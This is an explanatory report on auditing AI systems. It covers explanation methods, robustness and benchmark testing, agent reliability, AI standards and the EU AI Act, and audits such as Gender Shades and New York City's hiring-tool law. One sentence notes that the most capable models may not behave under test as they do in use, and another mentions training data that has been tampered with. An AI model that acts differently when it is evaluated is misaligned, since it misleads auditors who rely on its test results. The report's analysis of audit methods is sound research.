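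Different explanation methods can disagree even more. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to the same predictions. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. In one test on images, by contrast, two of the methods agreed closely. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had met such disagreements in their work. When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved them, 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing.

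Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers define "smallest" in several ways, so one case can have several valid explanations. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that she would have been approved if she had asked for €2,000 less, or if she had been in her job for another year. It could choose whichever explanation draws less attention to a questionable part of the model.

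### Can an auditor check an explanation?

An auditor can look for electricity bills to check a company's reported energy use. There is usually no similar record for checking an explanation of a model's decision. A bank's files, for example, don't record the model's "main reason" for a decision. A regulator could make explanations repeatable by prescribing one method and all its settings, including the background data, but the explanation that two auditors then both got might not be a good one.

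Hwang and colleagues tested whether replacing SHAP's background records with a small set of typical ones would make it more stable. The explanations varied much less between runs. But for one model on the larger lending dataset, the top three reasons differed substantially from those calculated with the full training data in 89% of comparisons. With ordinary random sampling, the figure was 6%. The researchers note that the two calculations arguably have different targets, so neither is simply wrong. A regulator would have to decide which target matters.

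An outside auditor has a further problem if the company may be dishonest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied explanations that replace a complex model with a simple rule in a small region around one case. Their auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, and must estimate how often the simple rules match the model. To test a rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the auditor needs a larger sample when the regions are smaller.

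With many inputs, these regions can become extremely small. Suppose a rule covers the middle half of each input's range, for 20 unrelated inputs. Only about one applicant in a million meets all 20 conditions, so an auditor with 10,000 cases will almost certainly have none to test the rule on. The proof doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define such a region. It also assumes that the auditor cannot query the model freely or inspect its parameters, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need more access. Even a successful check would show only that the explanations match the model locally, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

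Applicants who want to challenge a decision are in a still weaker position. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who disputes a SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. This objection is much weaker for simple models. If a bank uses a table that awards points for each of ten answers, the applicant can see where she lost points and an auditor can check the addition. But complex models often predict more accurately, so requiring verifiable explanations might force some companies to give up accuracy.

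### Noise, new populations and attacks

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in which its developer trained and tested it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe three kinds of change that researchers study:

- **Noise:** small accidental errors in the input, such as a typing mistake on a loan application.
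- **A changed population:** cases that differ systematically from the training data. A new X-ray machine, for example, can change how every image looks to a diagnostic system.
- **Deliberate attack:** someone alters the input to produce a wrong result, often in a way that people cannot see.

The usual test compares accuracy on ordinary cases with accuracy on changed ones. The invented figures below illustrate how far the results can diverge for a single loan model.

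| Test cases | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary past applications | 90% |
| The same applications with small typing errors | 89% |
| Applicants from a region where the bank has just begun lending | 74% |
| Applications that a fraudster has adapted to the model | 35% |

This model tolerates noise but performs badly on new applicants and very badly against fraud. A model that used only verified tax records would resist fraud well, but it could fail for recent immigrants who have no such records.

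The choice of measure also affects the result. One common measure divides accuracy on the changed cases by accuracy on the ordinary ones. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, while one whose accuracy falls from 60% to 57% scores 0.95. The second model looks more robust, but it is wrong more than twice as often on the changed cases. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual predictions change. If typing errors turn 50 correct predictions into wrong ones and 50 wrong ones into correct ones, 100 people receive a different prediction with no change in accuracy.

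The AI Act doesn't resolve these choices. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and "resilient" to attacks, but the article sets no numbers. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics they used.

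Nolte and colleagues interpret "as resilient as possible" as a standard that depends on the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements, so the required level of resilience can change over time. The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle but does not define the word or specify how much variation is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues think full protection against attacks is unachievable, because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each new defence.

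A single failure limit for every high-risk system would make little sense, since a failure in a surgical robot is worse than one in a program that sorts job applications. But regulators and standards bodies in other fields do set limits for particular uses. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), US aviation rules aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The strictest level of an industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

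### How many clean tests are enough?

If a regulator did set a maximum failure rate, an auditor could calculate how many tests it would take to support a claim of meeting it. Suppose the auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

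(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. To support a claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, an auditor therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure. A claim of less than 0.1% requires about 3,000. If the auditor sees one failure, the 1% claim requires about 475 tests in total.

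The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass 300 tests without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. A low failure rate can also still produce many failures. A chatbot that answers ten million questions a day with a failure rate of 0.1% fails 10,000 times a day.

Very strict targets are impractical to test directly. Showing that a system meets the industrial standard's limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The aviation target would take three billion hours of flight without a catastrophic failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Most of the evidence for such targets has to come from other sources, such as the design of the system and its backups.

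The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The tests must be a random sample of the cases the system will handle, and the result of one test must not depend on another. The auditor must recognise every failure. The system must not change afterwards, and it must behave under test as it does in use, which is uncertain for the most capable models. If the bank starts lending in a new region, 3,000 tests without a failure on last year's applicants no longer support a claim about next year's.

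A deliberate attack breaks the first assumption. A model that fails on one input in a million has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, but an attacker searches for the input that works and can reuse it once found. If a red team tries 300 attacks and none succeeds, the auditor also cannot use the rule to conclude that fewer than 1% of future attacks will succeed, because the next attacker may use a method the red team never tried.

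Tests from a single source violate the assumption of independence. Suppose an auditor writes ten questions and has a program produce 30 versions of each. If all versions of a question pass or fail together, the 300 tests contain only as much information as ten. Even if the system passes them all, a failure rate of up to about 26% remains plausible, compared with about 1% for 300 independent tests. When the versions are only partly related, the limit lies between these two figures, and the auditor has to estimate how closely related they are.

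### Benchmarks for language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers of general models use benchmarks to support many of their claims. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their tasks. The 3/n rule requires random sampling, so for most of these benchmarks it would not be valid even if a model made no mistakes.

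The reviewers also examined construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its name says. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with any evidence of validity, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a special format, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format. The review covers papers up to 2024 and excludes companies' private tests. Reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Still, an auditor who uses a score as evidence of "safety" should first check what the tasks contain.

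Scores are harder to interpret when test questions have leaked into a model's training data, because they then partly measure memory. Suppose a model has already seen 300 of the 1,000 questions on a test and answers all of these correctly, but gets 60% of the rest right. It will score 72%, and an auditor who relies on that figure will overestimate how well it will do on new questions. The risk is widespread, because 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Outsiders can seldom correct for leakage, since Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

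Scores also depend on the wording of the request and vary from one run to the next, as in the experiment on stereotyped answers. Runs differ because language models usually generate text partly at random. This variation matters most for agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as changing a booking or editing a database. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The second figure matters more to a customer who needs the agent to work every day.

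Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. One agent might complete the same half of its tasks in every run, while another completes each task in half its runs. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but cannot do this with the second.

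The researchers also tested whether agents coped with reworded instructions, with changes such as a new date format, and with faults such as a tool that stops responding. Good results on one of these tests do not guarantee good results on another. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that an agent may recover well from technical faults and still misread a reworded instruction.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Their overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and the agent's ability to predict its own failures, but another auditor could reasonably choose other weights. They left the severity of harmful failures out of the score because a rare disaster would barely change the average. They also left out deliberate attacks, so a high score is not evidence that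 an agent can resist them. The study used only two benchmarks. It appeared in February 2026, and newer models may do better.

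## Which standards exist, and why have they not settled the criteria?

Most existing AI standards set requirements for how an organisation manages its AI but don't specify how well the AI must perform. An auditor can use them to check, for example, whether a bank has assessed the risks of its loan model, made someone responsible for it and kept its test results, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for the model or define a measure of fairness.

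| Standard | What it covers | What a reader can conclude from a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | The organisation has a working system for setting objectives, handling risks and correcting problems |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Companies that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier meets requirements for competence and procedure |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | The organisation carried out the recommended activities that the auditor checked (NIST issues no certificate) |
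| EN 18286 | Quality management at providers of high-risk AI | The provider has the management system that the EU's AI Act requires |
| SOC 2 | Controls at a company that provides services to others | An accountant considers the controls adequate, for example for security |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents and the safeguards around them | The agent met the standard's requirements when the assessors last tested it |

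### Standards for organisations and for agents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard. It requires an organisation to set objectives for its AI, assess the AI's risks and effects on people, choose safeguards and correct the problems it finds. A certification company checks this by interviewing staff and sampling records, and normally returns every year during the certificate's three-year term. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for certification companies, such as the competence of their auditors. It should make certificates from different companies more comparable, but it adds no requirements for how well a model must perform.

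The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, recommends among other things that organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An auditor can confirm that a bank did this, but two banks could use different measures, accept very different results and both satisfy the framework. In 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, but that order is now defunct (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*).

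AIUC-1 comes closer to checking what a system does. The American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now offer certification under this standard together with a SOC 2 examination. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the package includes technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and so has an interest in that market. Quarterly tests limit how long a certificate can rely on results for an outdated version, although a provider may change an agent several times between tests. A pass also depends on which tasks and attacks the testers choose. AIUC-1 is a standard for agents, so it is of little use for a conventional loan model.

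### A valid certificate and a bad model

Suppose the bank holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its procedure requires staff to test the loan model every January and report to a risk committee. This January they find that 12% of approved borrowers in a new region have defaulted, compared with 5% elsewhere. The committee records the problem, tells a manager to replace the model by December and accepts the risk until then. In June the certification auditor reads the test report and the minutes, and sees that everyone followed the procedure. The bank keeps its certificate, and the model continues to approve loans that people in the region cannot repay.

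The auditor made no mistake, because the audit checked whether the bank finds and handles problems, and the bank did both, though slowly. The result could have been worse if the bank had never compared regions. An auditor might then object, because the standard requires the bank to assess the effects on people, but the bank still has wide discretion over what to measure and which results to accept.

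A certificate of this kind is useful to a customer who wants to know whether anyone at the bank will follow up a complaint. If the bank advertises it as proof of a good model, that is "audit-washing". The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses this term for audits that give false assurance, so that a company gets credit for compliance without doing the work. One of its examples is the outside assessment of a privacy programme that a company often has to obtain after a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment compares the programme with the company's own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period, including in cases that suggested violations of federal wiretapping law.

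The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had decided against this. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their overall objective and in what they mean by "risk". ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation would normally assess against its own objectives. The Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A loan model that wrongly refuses people may pose little risk to the bank's objectives but a large risk to applicants.

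### How a European standard acquires legal force

Since 1985 the EU has tended to put only essential requirements into its product laws and to leave the technical details to harmonised standards, which the Commission asks a recognised standards body to write. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National members and other interested parties can comment on a draft during the enquiry stage, and the members normally hold a formal vote on the final text.

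The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may use another method but must show that it satisfies the law. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

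Parts of the checklist the Commission uses for its review resemble the accountants' rules on suitable criteria. The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. But the text should also avoid interpreting the law, which is hard to reconcile with being that clear. For example, a committee that sets Article 15's "appropriate level" of accuracy at 90% comes close to interpreting the law, while one that lets each provider set the level leaves room for arbitrary choices. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

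### One harmonised standard so far

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission renewed the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a presentation from the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. Most of the standards were late whichever date is correct.

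To save time, CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut that they call exceptional and temporary. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, so a provider who follows it gains no presumption that its data are free of bias or that its model is robust. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard "changes everything" is therefore an exaggeration.

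The other standards the Commission requested were still in development in October. Two of them, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), had reached the enquiry stage in May. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, but only EN 18286 carries a presumption of conformity with the Act.

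By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for the most capable general models. It refers their providers to a Code of Practice, which can help them comply, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

The delays led the EU to change the law. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, late standards and late national structures for governance and conformity assessment had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

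The postponement also affects which systems the rules will cover. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems in the first group that are on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A loan model sold earlier in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as nobody does so. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

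### Who checks conformity

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and public benefits, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. Under this procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system conforms.

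Notified bodies are mainly involved in regulated products and biometrics. A medical device that already needs a notified body's approval under medical device law goes through the same procedure, with the AI requirements added. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, for the Act's technical requirements. No such standards have been cited yet, so these providers would have to use a notified body.

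Because the standards are missing, the maker of a facial recognition system must accept an outside check by a notified body, while the maker of a loan model decides alone what an "appropriate level" of accuracy is. The notified body must also form its own view of what is appropriate until it has a standard to apply, and another notified body could reach a different one.

### Audits in the research literature

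Like standards bodies, researchers have not agreed on criteria for audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. Such an audit might test whether a language model's summaries of patient records cause errors in a second program that predicts each patient's risk. Of 4,259 documents, 58 met the review's conditions for inclusion.

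These 58 documents described more than 28 approaches and aimed to assess 33 qualities, with an average of seven per document. Technical performance appeared in 69% of them and transparency in 57%. Compatibility, meaning whether connected parts work together properly, appeared in only about 10%, although it is central to this kind of audit. Some researchers treated a test of the model as a test of the whole system. For example, one study claimed to audit melanoma classification systems but measured only the models' performance.

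About two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where independent auditors follow recognised standards and test whole systems for system-level faults. They conclude that most of these AI exercises resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

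The review covers only one kind of audit, and its literature search ended in November 2024. Many of the documents it reviewed are older than ISO/IEC 42001 and could not have cited it. The review also left out ISO standards themselves, partly for lack of access. So its figures are good evidence that researchers keep inventing new methods, but weaker evidence about what certification companies do now.

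### Why agreement is slow

Robustness and explanations of decisions lack criteria partly because the methods for measuring them are immature. For example, JTC 21 cannot write a reproducible test of a loan model's explanations while those explanations vary between runs, though better research could solve this. Fairness already has precise measures, so immature measurement does not explain why it lacks criteria too.

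The main obstacle to a fairness standard is disagreement about values. A technical committee that picked one measure of fairness would be settling a political question for every provider in Europe. It is safer for the committee to require each provider to choose a measure and justify it. An auditor can verify compliance with that requirement without learning whether the outcome is fair.

Differences between uses are another obstacle, and probably the best explanation of why management standards came first. EN 18286 is not specific to any sector. Any provider can plan its tests and record the results, but a sensible failure limit depends on the use. Agreement on performance is therefore likely to come one use at a time. The 2026 amendments move toward this for regulated products. According to Orrick, the Commission must now request standards that cover both the AI Act and the existing product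 laws.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that companies should take an active part because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. An association of small businesses leads the working group for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.

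These facts weaken the complaint but don't refute it. The number of experts is a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years and a large company can more easily pay someone to attend every meeting. The Commission acknowledges that groups representing consumers, workers and small firms struggle with the length and cost of the process. Outsiders also cannot check who the experts work for, because the committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations.

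The Commission has some control over the standards. In a letter to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) denied responsibility for what CEN and CENELEC write and said it could only endorse or reject finished standards. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission (2026) accepted that a 2016 court ruling requires it to monitor the work in detail. The case record published with that reply shows that the Ombudsman found no maladministration. Even so, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness two days after that decision.

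Industry influence is unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of agreement. The documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed contained dozens of incompatible approaches, even though about four-fifths were journal or conference papers and only about 5% were industry white papers. Industry may well have softened some requirements, but the public evidence does not show how much.

### Would an independent standards board help?

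Manheim and colleagues argue that AI needs a permanent board to write and maintain audit standards. They distinguish standards for AI systems, which set out what a system or its developer must do, from standards for auditing, which set out how auditors should work. The board would be independent of the companies under audit, involve the public and other affected groups, and revise its standards as the technology changed. They point to financial accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where similar bodies stop standards from becoming mere industry practice.

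One argument against fixed audit standards is that they go out of date quickly. In less than a year, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a more capable underlying model and then added the ability to read and produce images. An audit standard written for the original text-only product would have missed much of what the later version could do. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. For example, a model that writes code may pose little biological risk until someone else releases better tools for designing organisms.

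They also want auditors to examine how a developer builds a model, because tests of the finished product may not reveal that someone tampered with the training data. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process. But the bank's certificate shows the weakness of relying on a process audit alone, so a board would still need performance tests.

Writing those tests early risks making poor ones permanent. Suppose a standard requires a language model to pass 500 fixed questions about harmful requests. Developers will train for those questions, buyers will ask for the certificate, and auditors will invest in software to run the test. Even if researchers later show that the test predicts little about real use, all three groups will have reasons to keep it. If the standard is harmonised, providers who pass also keep their legal presumption of conformity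 until the Commission withdraws or restricts the standard's citation. The shortcut that CEN and CENELEC adopted increases the risk, because a standard can take effect while known objections are left for the next version.

This is a strong reason not to fix detailed tests now, but a weaker reason not to set up a board. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies go on choosing their own criteria in the meantime. A board could keep its rules on sampling, evidence and reporting stable, and let each technical test expire on a set date unless the board renews it. Buyers would find it harder to compare a certificate from 2027 with one from 2029, because the two systems would have passed different tests.

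A board could also come under industry influence, and Manheim and colleagues cite the regulation of medicines as a warning. Even an independent board would still depend on a legislature to choose between measures of fairness.

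## What have external audits found when they were carried out?

The auditors in the best-known cases had no agreed standards, so they took their criteria from sources such as a client's own claims, a city law or a list they wrote themselves. Several found serious faults. Only one of these cases had a follow-up that repeated the same test to see whether the systems had improved.

### Gender Shades

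In *Gender Shades*, the study that Nandi cites, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess gender from photographs. They had only black-box access, so they sent in photographs and recorded the answers. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80% in one and 86% in another), so they made their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale.

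The table shows the share of faces that each program got wrong. The last column comes from a repeat of the test in 2018.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The well-known contrast between error rates of 34.7% and 0.8% compares IBM's program with one from Face++, a Chinese company. The gap within IBM's own results was slightly larger. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each program's errors.

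The African parliaments' portraits tended to be of lower quality, which could have explained part of this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were sharp and consistent and showed people of many skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru compared error rates between groups but set no limit on how far the rates could differ. The gaps they found were so large that a limit was hardly necessary. If the gap had been three percentage points, readers would have had to decide for themselves whether the programs had failed.

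Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the 2018 test and published it a year later as *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions before the test, and these made fewer errors on darker-skinned women, though IBM's still misclassified about one in six. The test also covered programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not included. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

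The comparison suggests that public criticism of the three named companies had an effect, since their competitors had access to similar technology and still did badly. This isn't proof, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The three companies could also download the photographs, so some of their improvement may be limited to those photographs.

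### An audit that the vendor paid for

Pymetrics, a US company, sold software that screened job applicants by how they played computer games. It paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to audit the software, and Christo Wilson and colleagues published the results in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The auditors could read the source code, which Buolamwini and Gebru could not. Their main criterion was the company's claim that it checked its screening models against the four-fifths rule before customers used them. They concluded that the software did what the company claimed.

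The audit did not cover whether people who do well in the games also do well in the job. An employer would have to answer that question in the second step of a disparate-impact case. A lottery would also satisfy the four-fifths rule, given enough applicants, so satisfying the rule does not show that the games identify good employees.

Critics also objected to the auditors' relationship with Pymetrics. The company paid for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including its chief executive. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft discussed the case in a 2022 paper on corporate influence at the conference where the audit appeared. In the audit's favour, outsiders could not have read the code without the company's cooperation, and the published paper states who took part. But an audit that confirms a claim the company chose gives it no reason to change its product.

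### What New York City's law requires

New York City's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference between the groups. If 100 people from each of two groups apply and 50 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.04/0.16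 = 0.25.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it does not stop an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.4 from continuing to use the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight needs an audit if an interview and references count for 30% each, but not if the interview counts for the other 60%.

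### How many employers posted audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to half an hour per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University's graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

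Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining may be rational, because the fine for a single violation cannot exceed $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in court. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the posted audits probably show better results than the unposted ones.

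### What the posted audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found contain 116 audits, and 53% of these include at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure can be reconciled with the earlier one because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios, and the 53% counts every audit with even one low ratio.

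Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law allows "test data" where an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor used a random-number generator to produce scores for invented applicants. Such an audit doesn't measure how the tool treats people. Employers may also pool their data with those of other companies that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

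Auditors applied the impact ratio inconsistently, even though the law gives an exact formula for it. The ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data were a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the impact ratio is 0.9. Now suppose nobody recorded the group of another 100 applicants, and all of them belong to group B. If the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate is 90/300 = 0.30 and its impact ratio is 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio is about 1.27.

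Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit disclosed how many people were missing. In 70% of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. This result allows for all the missing applicants belonging to one group, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share of cases below 0.8 fell to 28%.

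Some companies made broad claims despite these gaps. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an external audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

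The department had also checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They attributed the difference to the department's procedures, since it had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Lack of expertise probably contributed. The department's commissioner had told the city council earlier that year, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work.

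All 32 companies had posted audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that posted nothing. The 17 findings are potential violations that nobody has tested in a hearing.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly and to consult technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint and would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so gains from stricter enforcement.

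*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a research division for complex investigations, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is among the department's early priorities, so employers are now more likely to be caught than they were in 2023.

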